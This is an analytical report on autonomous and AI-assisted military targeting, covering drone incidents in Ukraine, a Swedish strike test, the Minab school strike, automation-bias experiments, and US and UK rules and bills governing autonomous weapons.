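The attack on Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, which Moffett discussed as a possible war crime, left the most physical evidence. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported the findings of Ukrainian officials and drone experts who studied wreckage from this and other attacks in the city. The weapon was a Molniya, a small Russian drone that looks like a model airplane. It was heading for a petrol station when it hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

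Investigators built their case from several findings, which are not equally strong:

- **No antennas.** The drones had cameras but nothing with which to communicate with an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in the group transmitted a radio signal. This makes it very unlikely that a pilot was steering. But a drone that flies to preset coordinates doesn't need an antenna either.
- **An Nvidia computer.** Reporters photographed the computers in two other recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed that they were its Jetson Orin model. Images of the terrain were stored on the computer from the Zaporizhzhia drone, so it could have been there to help the drone navigate by landmarks.
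- **The target code.** Ukrainian experts said they had read code that showed what kinds of object the drone would recognize and attack, such as propane tanks. Of the three findings, only this one bears directly on who or what chose the target.

The code is also the hardest part for outsiders to check, because Ukrainian officials described it to reporters but did not publish it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the photographs do not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Still, the account has physical evidence and confirmation from a company with no reason to want the association, so it is much better supported than the Libyan case.

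The word "fully" in the headlines is more doubtful. By Kramer's account, Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and the software chose what to hit once it got there. This could count as an autonomous choice of target, or only as a choice of where to aim at a target that people had already picked. The American definition doesn't clearly settle the question, because it allows an operator to select a "specific target group."

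The drone hit the wall on its way to something else, so the software did not choose to kill those three people either. Ordinary artillery also kills people when it misses its target.

Ukraine says that Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, on petrol stations and military recruitment centers. Meduza cites Ukraine's former defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that Ukraine is running its own tests of software that selects targets in Crimea. As of August, there were no reports of deaths from these tests. Meduza reports that until now machine vision has been used on a large scale only to lock on to a target that an operator has chosen.

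### A test range in Sweden

In January 2026 a small drone took off over a snowy test range in Sweden, detected several objects, ranked an armored engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. BAE Systems supplied the drone, called ALMA, and the Swedish startup Scaleout supplied the software. The test became widely known only in September.

Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, reported the test under a headline about drones that need no human input and no outside communications. But the full title of Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) adds that the software relied on a map a human had drawn. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian account based on Amir's article, people defined the mission, set its limits and pressed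 the button to start. The software then did the job without help, but the drone stayed connected throughout and a pilot stood by to step in if needed.

DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defense startups, selected Scaleout as one of its innovators for 2025, according to Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*. That selection doesn't mean the alliance ordered this test, as the term "NATO-backed" might suggest.

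The software automated nearly the whole targeting sequence: finding, identifying, ranking, selecting and striking. The test conditions were easy, with a few objects on a range and presumably no civilians or decoys. As with the armored column on an empty road, false alerts are rare when most of the objects are real targets. One successful attack also gives almost no information about the error rate, since software that chose wrongly a third of the time would still succeed in a single trial two times in three.

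BAE's press release about the three-day event that included the demonstration did not mention the strike. The company may have left it out from embarrassment, or only because a single bomb did not seem like the main news at an event where some 20 companies were showing products.

Sweden bought a more conventional system that August. According to Nordic Defence Sector, the order pairs the Astero, a reconnaissance drone that finds and tracks targets, with the Raptor 2, an attack drone that strikes them, and the manufacturer's software links the two. The system still brings finding and striking targets closer together, but it does so by connecting two aircraft.

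A test at a Florida range the same January automated a different part of the work. *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* (Prus, 2026), which relays the manufacturer's account, reports that one operator commanded three drones that destroyed three separate targets. The test is better evidence that one person can run several attacks at once than that software can choose targets.

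### Britain's plans

Britain is putting much of its effort into the software that connects drones to their commanders. The government's defense review of June 2025 promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, backed by more than £1 billion. Drone Wars UK describes it as a network that links the sensors that find targets to commanders supported by AI, and then to weapons. The aim is to shorten the time between identifying a target and attacking it.

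In July 2025 the Ministry of Defence invited companies to develop AI that supports targeting decisions for the British Army, and 26 have since received contracts, according to Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code*. The tender concentrates on the "Decide" part, between finding a target and striking it, which is roughly where people select and approve targets in the seven-step targeting sequence. Britain could therefore automate much of an attack without changing any of its drones.

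The ministry says it has no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon and that there must be "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Drone Wars UK calls this too vague to mean anything. The phrase doesn't specify when a person must be involved or in what, so a drone might satisfy it even if its operator chose only an area. Chris Cole, the group's director, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting "will inevitably mean more civilian casualties." That claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because the effect depends on how commanders use the time they save.

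Britain's new government has renewed its commitment to military AI, according to *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026). In November, *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, criticized the plans over human control and civilian casualties, and added that the ministry fails to record the civilian harm it causes. The last objection is the most practical, because without a count from before the software arrived, nobody will be able to tell whether it increased or reduced that harm.

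So far Britain has plans, contracts and a mock headquarters that the ministry showed to journalists. These are evidence of what an armed force wants, but Britain has not yet provided a case of software choosing a target in combat.

### Routine, rare and held back

| Case | What the software reportedly chose | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-stage guidance, Ukraine and Russia | Nothing, since a pilot had chosen the target | Recovered hardware, large orders, use by both armies | Strong |
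| Swedish test, 2026 | One vehicle among several on a range | Press reports of a company demonstration | Fairly strong |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | An object at a petrol station that people had chosen | Wreckage, and code that Ukrainian experts read | Fairly strong |
| Saker Scout, 2023 | Military equipment | The company's statement | Weak |
| Near Chasiv Yar, 2024 | Anything in an area | A developer's account, with no footage | Weak |
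| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | Soldiers and convoys, if it chose at all | A short passage in a UN report | Very weak |

The evidence is weaker for attacks in which software has more freedom to choose the target. Armed forces may hardly ever let software search a wide area and attack what it finds, which would leave little to document. Or they may do it more often than the record suggests, using drones that send no video and destroy themselves, and have good reasons to keep it secret. Companies looking for customers distort the record in the other direction by claiming more autonomy than their weapons have. It is hard to say whether secrecy or exaggeration has the larger effect.

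Armies now order thousands of copies of software that recognizes objects and follows a chosen target to impact, and they no longer treat it as an experiment. Software still rarely selects the target in combat, and the better-documented examples are trials. The Molniya and the Saker Scout give some support to the idea that armies acquire the parts of an automatic attack system first, because both drones received new software for a job that people had been doing. The Swedish drone supports this idea less, because its developers openly set out to demonstrate an automatic attack.

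Several forces also used less autonomy than their equipment apparently allowed. Kokhanovskyy's method went no further than a test, Saker's customers mostly kept an operator, and the Swedish team had a pilot ready to take over. The reasons probably range from legal rules to doubts about reliability, and a force that holds back because its software is poor may stop holding back once the software improves.

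No public record yet documents software choosing a particular person as a target and killing them. Kokhanovskyy's account comes closest, but there is no footage to support it.

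## Does a person who only approves still decide?

Armed forces that use targeting software usually stress that a person approves each attack. But that person may spend ten minutes checking the target or just click once, and either may count as approval under an army's rules. A person who approves a target has decided to attack it only if they could have noticed a mistake and refused. That becomes harder when they have less time, less information of their own or more recommendations to judge, and an army can change all of these without removing the approval step.

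### What happens as recommendations multiply

Suppose one operator has to judge everything the software proposes. At six recommendations an hour, the operator has ten minutes for each, which is enough to look at yesterday's video or call a unit that knows the area. At 60 an hour, there is one minute for a careful look at the screen. At 720 an hour, there are five seconds, about enough to read the label and glance at the picture.

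An army can allow more time for each decision by adding people. The US Army's goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour would give one person 3.6 seconds for each, but 20 people sharing the work would have 72 seconds for each. So a large number of targets does not prove that nobody checked them. However, armies buy targeting software partly to do the same work with fewer people.

The reviewer needs time to catch false alerts. In the earlier example of 10,000 objects, the software raised an average of 147 alerts, 99.5 of them false. This table assumes the reviewer approves every real target and varies only the share of false alerts they catch.

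| False alerts caught | False alerts approved | Share of approved attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5 | 68% |
| 30% | about 70 | 59% |
| 90% | about 10 | 17% |
| 99% | about 1 | 2% |

A reviewer who catches 30% of false alerts is only slightly better than no reviewer, yet the army could truthfully report that a person approved every attack. Outsiders rarely learn what share real reviewers catch, so they can't tell which row describes a particular headquarters.

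Extra time is not much use to a reviewer without extra information. Someone who sees only the picture the software used can spot a tractor labeled as a tank, but can't discover that the barracks in the picture became a clinic last year. Adding a second reviewer has the same limit. If two people each catch 90% of false alerts and their mistakes are unrelated, about one false alert out of 100 gets past both, compared with ten for a single reviewer. But if both rely on the same out-of-date file, the second may catch nothing that the first missed.

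In a hypothetical scenario on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, an ally's software recommends a target with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorize the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. Allied analysts whom the commander has never met spent 16 hours studying the target. The commander can't repeat their work or fully audit the software in 90 seconds, so the decision is mostly about whether to trust the ally.

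The best-known allegation of hasty approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that helped find suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Staff reportedly approved some recommendations after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military called the magazine's figures baseless and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) consider the 20-second claim probably incorrect. They think the important choice was how much confidence commanders required before accepting a target. People did make that choice, but in advance and for a whole class of targets.

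### Experiments on trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's good advice and relying on one's own judgment.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They registered their hypotheses before running the experiment. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

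In most rounds, the participant then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice would be right.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners distrust AI slightly, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people with more knowledge become cautious again. The pattern is plausible, but changing an answer is an imperfect measure of bias, because people should change their answer when the advice is correct.

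The later experiment by Kahn and colleagues separates right advice from wrong. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0%. For only the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and views of AI.

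So the cadets were less than half as likely to make a mistake by following the machine. Their training may explain this, but the experiment can't show that it does. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and in practice they identified 52% of the aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing, while the cadets identified 77%. Statistical adjustment accounts for some of these differences but probably not all.

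Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, which would mean that distrust was much more common than excessive trust. These figures probably exaggerate distrust, because the researchers count advice as followed only if the person switched to it. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 524 easy rounds with AI advice, and they report 516 trials. They therefore seem to include nearly all of these rounds, even those in which a cadet was right from the start and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues accept that people may have kept their answers out of confidence, not distrust.

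A better example of harmful distrust is from 1988, when the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Telling crews to be more skeptical of machines would not have helped.

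The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. The description made little difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust. It would be in ordinary life, but in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. An officer who trusts tested systems still depends on someone having tested them honestly, in conditions like those the officer faces.

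Both experiments also made independent judgment easier than a real targeting system might. Participants judged one aircraft at a time and gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. If software has already outlined a truck in yellow on the screen, an analyst sees the software's answer before forming an opinion. An army could hide the label until the analyst has answered, as the experiments did, but this would use up some of the time the software is supposed to save.

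More accurate software won't necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army improves its software so that it produces 20 false alerts instead of 99.5, but its reviewers relax and catch 30% of them instead of 90%. The reviewers would then approve 14 false alerts, compared with 10 before. An army that tested only the software would miss this increase and expect fewer wrongful attacks. A large enough improvement in the software would still outweigh any loss of vigilance.

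### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to both human and machine failures. The Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe made errors, and crews habitually left the batteries on automatic settings.

The first was the British Tornado described earlier. The crew that approved the launch had less than ten seconds between detecting the aircraft and hitting it, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate military AI.

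The Army responded by putting the launchers on standby, so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before a missile could fire. The second accident happened when an officer ordered the launchers back to ready status, meaning only to prepare them, and the system automatically attacked what turned out to be an American F/A-18 jet. In an account that Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes, John Hawley, who studied the Patriot for the Army, wrote that the officer either did not know or did not remember what the order would do.

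In the first case, a person approved an attack without being able to judge it. In the second, a person set off an attack without meaning to approve one, through the step that the Army had added to restore human control. Adding a person to the sequence therefore doesn't guarantee a decision, because the person also has to know what their action will do.

The Patriot is an imperfect comparison for drones because drone crews usually have longer to decide. The Patriot's software also followed fixed rules, so investigators could work out afterward why it had fired. That might be harder with a modern recognition program, which learns its rules from examples.

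### The school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The chair of a UN fact-finding mission said the attack killed more than 168 people, most of them schoolgirls, according to UN News (2026), though other counts differ. The weapon was not a drone, but critics soon suspected that AI had picked the target.

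The evidence about the intelligence failure is fairly good. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault. Findings reported that month attributed the strike to outdated targeting data, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using such data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The school building once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound but was walled off from it between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite analysis by Amnesty International described in Air Force Times. An American analyst flagged the changes in 2019. Investigators found that others had missed the analyst's note and that the military's systems did not share information properly, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

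The role of AI is much less clear. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who blamed human intelligence work. They thought the compound had probably been on a target list that the military compiled over decades, and said that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. This account is plausible, but it is early and comes from unnamed sources, some of whom were describing how the system usually works.

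The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame. It added that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder repeated earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, and none establishes whether software proposed the school, ranked it or had nothing to do with it.

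More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on March 12 whether Maven had identified the school as a target. As of July, the administration had still not formally released the investigation's findings (Associated Press, 2026). By mid-October, the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November elections, according to *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026).

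The critics who testified on September 16 made a broader allegation to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives. They said that AI can shape the decisions that lead to a strike while a person remains formally responsible for it. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In her view, the person making the final decision often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge the software. This is a reasonable account of how approval can fail, but it is not evidence about what any software did at Minab.

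The strike supports part of Mysyshyn's argument, whether or not AI was involved. Albergotti's sources said that people would normally have reviewed the target again in the day or two before the attack. Unless they compared new satellite images with old ones, they had little reason to doubt that it was still military. If they did not make that comparison, they had plenty of time by the standards of automated targeting but still lacked the crucial information that the target was no longer military.

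CNN's sources gave a different and rather worse account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said the Pentagon's targeting platform had repeatedly warned users to recheck old intelligence, and that users ignored the warnings for "expediency." In that case the machine's warning was right and people overrode it, as on the Vincennes. The pace of AI-assisted targeting might have encouraged the haste, but no published finding establishes that it did.

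US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The AI could well help, since software is good at comparing thousands of old and new images. It would help less if staff ignored the new warnings too, or took the lack of a warning as proof that a target was safe to attack.

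### A minimum of five seconds

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that have to react immediately would be exempt. The group also wants developers to document their systems' training data and known failures before winning a contract.

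The number comes from research on how quickly people grasp a situation. According to the group, people understand very little in under three seconds and gain little more after about seven. One of the two studies it cites tested drivers of simulated automated cars in a laboratory. Those drivers had to work out where the other cars were, which is much easier than judging whether the people beside a truck are soldiers.

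The proposal also conflicts with the group's own argument about the Patriot shootings, that a crew with ten seconds or less could not properly assess and override a recommendation. A five-second rule would have permitted the attack on the Tornado, even without the exemption for defensive systems.

A minimum window does not necessarily require anyone to approve an attack, either. The imaginary drone that attacks unless its operator objects within 20 seconds would satisfy a five-second minimum. The group intends human authorization to become the norm, but for that the law would have to require the weapon to hold its fire if nobody answers. It would also have to specify whether windows can overlap, because an operator in charge of 30 drones might receive six proposals at once, each with its own five-second window.

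When jamming cuts a drone's radio link, no one can send it a decision, so commanders would want waivers in the same conditions that push armies toward autonomous weapons. If waivers became routine, the rule would mostly restrict weapons that armies had little need to automate. It would also do nothing about a case like Minab, where the reviewers apparently had a day or more.

Still, a fixed number can be checked, unlike the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment." An inspector with access to a weapon's logs can see whether the operator had five seconds. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the window is necessary for judgment but admits that operators also need training, a clear display and commanders who expect them to question the software.

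The Cove proposes procedures that deal more directly with information. A second officer would have to authorize AI-recommended strikes above a certain level of risk. The legal officer would ask whether the force could identify the target as lawful from evidence it holds independently of the AI. Staff would also flag recommendations from a recently updated model or one whose training data they could not trace. These checks take time, so the article allows a shorter version of one of them when a target is urgent. That is sensible, but a commander is also most likely to miss something when a target is urgent.

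### People misidentify targets too

Supporters of automation can reply that people make terrible mistakes without software too. Ray Ramos (2026) describes one in *We Shot the Wrong People*, an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. In August 2009, he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a 27-hour battle in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one of them nearly lost his eyesight.

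Ramos thinks that software might have prevented this by combining the reports and flagging contradictions. He still wants a person to decide in ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt, hiding or planting a bomb, and he argues that soldiers can judge intent from context in a way that software can't. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are less confusing.

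Ramos's story supports the case for assistance better than the case against automation. He had experience, good soldiers and several sources, but he misjudged the situation because all the sources agreed. It is hard to know whether a machine with the same reports would have done worse. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. An operator who approves a recommendation after five seconds can accept the blame in the same way, but has had less chance to prevent the mistake.

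*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), by a robotics professor who used to fly Navy fighters, gives more weight to human error as an argument for machines. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident. The article argues that "meaningful human control" may mean very little when the human is rushed and overloaded. It proposes instead that anyone who wants to use an autonomous weapon should have to prove that the weapon identifies targets significantly better than people do in similar circumstances. It also argues that if a weapon passed, armies would be obliged to use it.

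In 2019 the professor thought machine vision was nowhere near that standard. It has improved a great deal since, but proving superiority is still hard because good results on a test range may not carry over to a city. A software error can also spread further than Ramos's single mistake on the mountain, because a flaw in a recognition program goes into every drone that runs it.

Comparing people with machines also leaves out the arrangement that armies mostly use, in which a person approves what the software suggests. The error rate of this arrangement depends on both the person and the software, so testing either one alone won't reveal it. An army could measure it by planting known false targets in its exercises, as airports test screeners by inserting images of weapons into baggage X-rays. If reviewers caught only 30 of 100 false targets, the army would need to give them more time, more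 colleagues or better evidence, even if they had followed every rule about approval.

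## Do national rules notice when a drone is upgraded?

American rules formally cover an upgrade that lets a drone choose its own targets. Senior Pentagon officials must approve it before development and again before the drone enters service. But the military branch that wants the upgrade decides whether it needs their approval. The Pentagon can also waive or rewrite the requirement, and in June 2026 the president ordered a rewrite. Britain has a vaguer standard and Ukraine a stricter one, and an American AI company has tried to set a limit by contract.

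### One drone under the American directive

The imaginary drone described earlier went through six versions and ended up hunting military trucks with nobody supervising it. If the US Army owned it, the main rule would be the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09.

The directive does not apply to the drone while it is unarmed, however autonomous it is. It also excludes systems that are not weapons. The Army could train the drone to find trucks, rank them and send their coordinates to an artillery battery without anyone having to consult the directive.

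Adding a missile that the crew guides by laser changes little, because the directive also excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand. The directive starts to apply once software suggests targets to the crew or steers a missile to a target they picked. The armed drone is then a semi-autonomous weapon. The Army has to test it in realistic conditions, train its operators, and make clear on the controls which actions the drone will take by itself. The drone still doesn't need special approval from the Pentagon's leadership.

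The veto version attacks any truck it finds unless the operator objects in time, so three people must approve it before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. It needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The unsupervised version needs the same approvals.

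The Army would need approval even though the drone is an old one, because the directive expressly includes modifications of weapons that were not autonomous before. Keeping the old mode available wouldn't help, because a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs approval too. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, ships, vehicles or other drones, but only if they attack objects and not people. A drone that hunts trucks on a road behind enemy lines would not be exempt, because it isn't defending any of these.

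The officials have to verify, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, and that its design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. So the written rules for American forces do require an institution to decide on an autonomous weapon, contrary to the claim that none has to. But the officials come in late, when the Army already has the aircraft, the missile, the recognition software and crews who are used to all three, and the only open question is whether to allow one new mode. That might make approval feel like a formality. It also means the Army would lose little if the officials refused, since it would keep a working drone.

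### Who decides that the rule applies?

The officials review only the weapons that each service decides to submit. A Pentagon working group can advise on whether a weapon needs approval, but only if the service asks. The Department of Defense also asks for a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt. An investigator could read that record after an accident, but the directive doesn't require anyone outside the service to agree with the decision beforehand.

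An honest program office could still get the answer wrong. It might describe its drone as attacking "the trucks of one convoy," which would be exempt as a specific target group, without realizing that the software counts every truck within five kilometers as part of the convoy.

The list of who must submit weapons for approval may soon be out of date as well. In September 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters. It is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities," and its leaders have written that he can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass a law. The 2023 directive, which predates the command, names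 the services, the special operations command and the defense agencies as the bodies that submit weapons. If the new command starts buying drones, somebody will have to add it to the list, and it will then classify its own products while pursuing a mission to "rapidly build and sustain" them.

### The word "intended"

A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior approval if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system." Only the operator's click prevents the self-steering drone from attacking automatically. If the drone's documents describe the click as part of every attack, the drone is exempt, even though a programmer might be able to remove the requirement in an afternoon. Anduril's Altius drones may be a real example.

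There is a decent reason for the rule to refer to intention, however. Almost any homing missile can hit something that nobody chose, if another vehicle drives into its field of view. A rule based only on what a weapon can do could require three senior Pentagon officials to review missiles that armed forces have used for decades. Basing the rule on intention excludes those missiles, but it also makes the classification depend on paperwork.

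The directive has two safeguards against the paperwork going out of date. First, commanders in the field need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption. A unit that replaced the click with a countdown without approval would be breaking this rule, but the breach might go unnoticed if the commander didn't understand what the new software did.

Testing is more likely to reveal an upgrade. Changes made after a weapon's first operational tests require further testing, which should identify any new "operating states." The Department of Defense adds that changes to the "state transition matrix," a table of which states a system can move between, may require testing the whole system again. The self-steering drone can move from "tracking" to "attacking" only when the operator clicks. The veto version can also do so when a countdown runs out, which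 adds an entry to the table even if the programmer changed only a few lines of code.

This is probably the part of the directive best suited to catching a small upgrade. But it depends on the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which decides what happens after the first tests. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

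An autonomous weapon that has been through senior review needs another if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. That would cover a drone approved for tanks in a desert and then sent to look for trucks in a city. Whether it covers software that engineers retrain overnight because the enemy has changed its camouflage is less clear. The directive gives no threshold for a substantial difference, and again the service makes the first judgment.

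### Waivers and secrecy

In cases of "urgent military need," any of the four officials involved in the senior reviews may ask the deputy defense secretary to waive them. As the directive is worded, a waiver removes these reviews but not the separate duties to test the weapon and have lawyers examine it.

Congress has been asking for more information about autonomous weapons. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, trace the requirements through three years of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy law. The 2024 law requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 law requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of a waiver and to give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration in an unclassified document.

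These notices arrive after the decision. At the pace of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces could strike about 10,000 targets before a notice was due. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the Pentagon doesn't have to send an update if a waiver outlasts its expected duration, so an urgent exception could quietly become permanent.

The public knows even less. According to Just Security, the natural reading is that the US military does not currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no known report contradicts this, but the Pentagon has not directly said so. Outsiders cannot tell whether the review has refused every proposal or no service has ever had to use it, so it is hard to say whether the directive has stopped an upgrade.

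### The revision ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. It ordered an updated directive within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that. No updated text appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon might have missed the deadline or issued the update without publishing it, so any changes are not yet publicly known.

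The memorandum gives mixed signals about where policy is heading. It tells agencies to adopt AI faster by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," and a program manager could easily see two rounds of senior approval as a barrier. It also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can do that with a drone that has no radio link once it is in the air, so this requirement, if taken seriously, would be an argument against unsupervised drones. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) says only that the order could signal a major change in policy, and the memorandum does not seem to support a stronger conclusion.

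Ten years passed between the directive's first version and its 2023 revision, and the technology changed a great deal in that time. The annual review could fix gaps sooner. It could also loosen the rule slightly each year as the weapons become more autonomous, with each change too small to attract much attention.

Two proposals for the revision address different gaps. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software at a headquarters if it can select and attack targets without further human action. Software like the Maven Smart System would stay outside this definition as long as a person orders each strike. CSIS also writes that the directive should cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill," which is much broader and might include a program that schedules ammunition deliveries. The narrower definition is workable, but the services would still have to review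 software that changes far more often than an aircraft does. CSIS wants American forces to start experimenting with autonomy now to avoid falling behind Russia, so its main aim is not to slow anything down.

Just Security proposes keeping the existing classes and clarifying what counts as a "specific target group." This matters for the drones sent after a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. At 30 kilometers an hour, the tanks could have scattered anywhere within ten kilometers of where they were seen, an area of about 314 square kilometers. If military vehicles were as common there as the trucks in the earlier example, one for every two square kilometers, that area would hold about 157 others. A rule that limited how old a sighting could be, or how far the drones could search, would stop the target from gradually widening from that formation to any tanks in the area.

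Neither proposal removes the word "intended." A drone whose software could attack alone, but whose documents require a click, would be exempt under both.

### What Congress might do

The main attraction of the bills that members of Congress introduced in 2026 is that Pentagon officials can't change a law by themselves, as they can a directive. Several of the bills came in the days just after the president's memorandum.

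The proposal that went furthest, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), came from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It became the basis of the autonomy rules in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill. According to Liang, the draft would write the existing review process into law and require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon. The military would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target and keep a central collection of failures and near misses. The draft also directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it would manage autonomous weapons rather than prevent them.

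Small Wars Journal (2026) credits the provision to an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly. The journal probably overstates the provision's effect when it says it would block the removal of people from the kill chain. The draft relies on the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment," which has never required a person to approve each attack. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes a second standard from the draft, that commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over lethal force, but a commander can be responsible for an attack that software carried out unsupervised.

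The original Coons-Reed bill set a stricter rule for weapons that no person continuously monitors, according to PolicyRisk's *S4707* (2026). The defense secretary would have to find such a weapon safer than verified alternatives, notify Congress, and wait 30 days for objections. The rule would cover unsupervised drones. It would also involve Congress beforehand, which none of the current reporting laws do.

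The House committee's draft requires much less. It gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy and leaves most of the content to the Pentagon, but requires procedures for identifying the person who authorizes, supervises and ends each use of force. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate draft does not directly address the urgent-need waiver. If Congress wrote the review into law without a waiver, commanders might have no lawful way to skip it in an emergency. If the waiver survived, the review could still be waived, as it can be under the directive.

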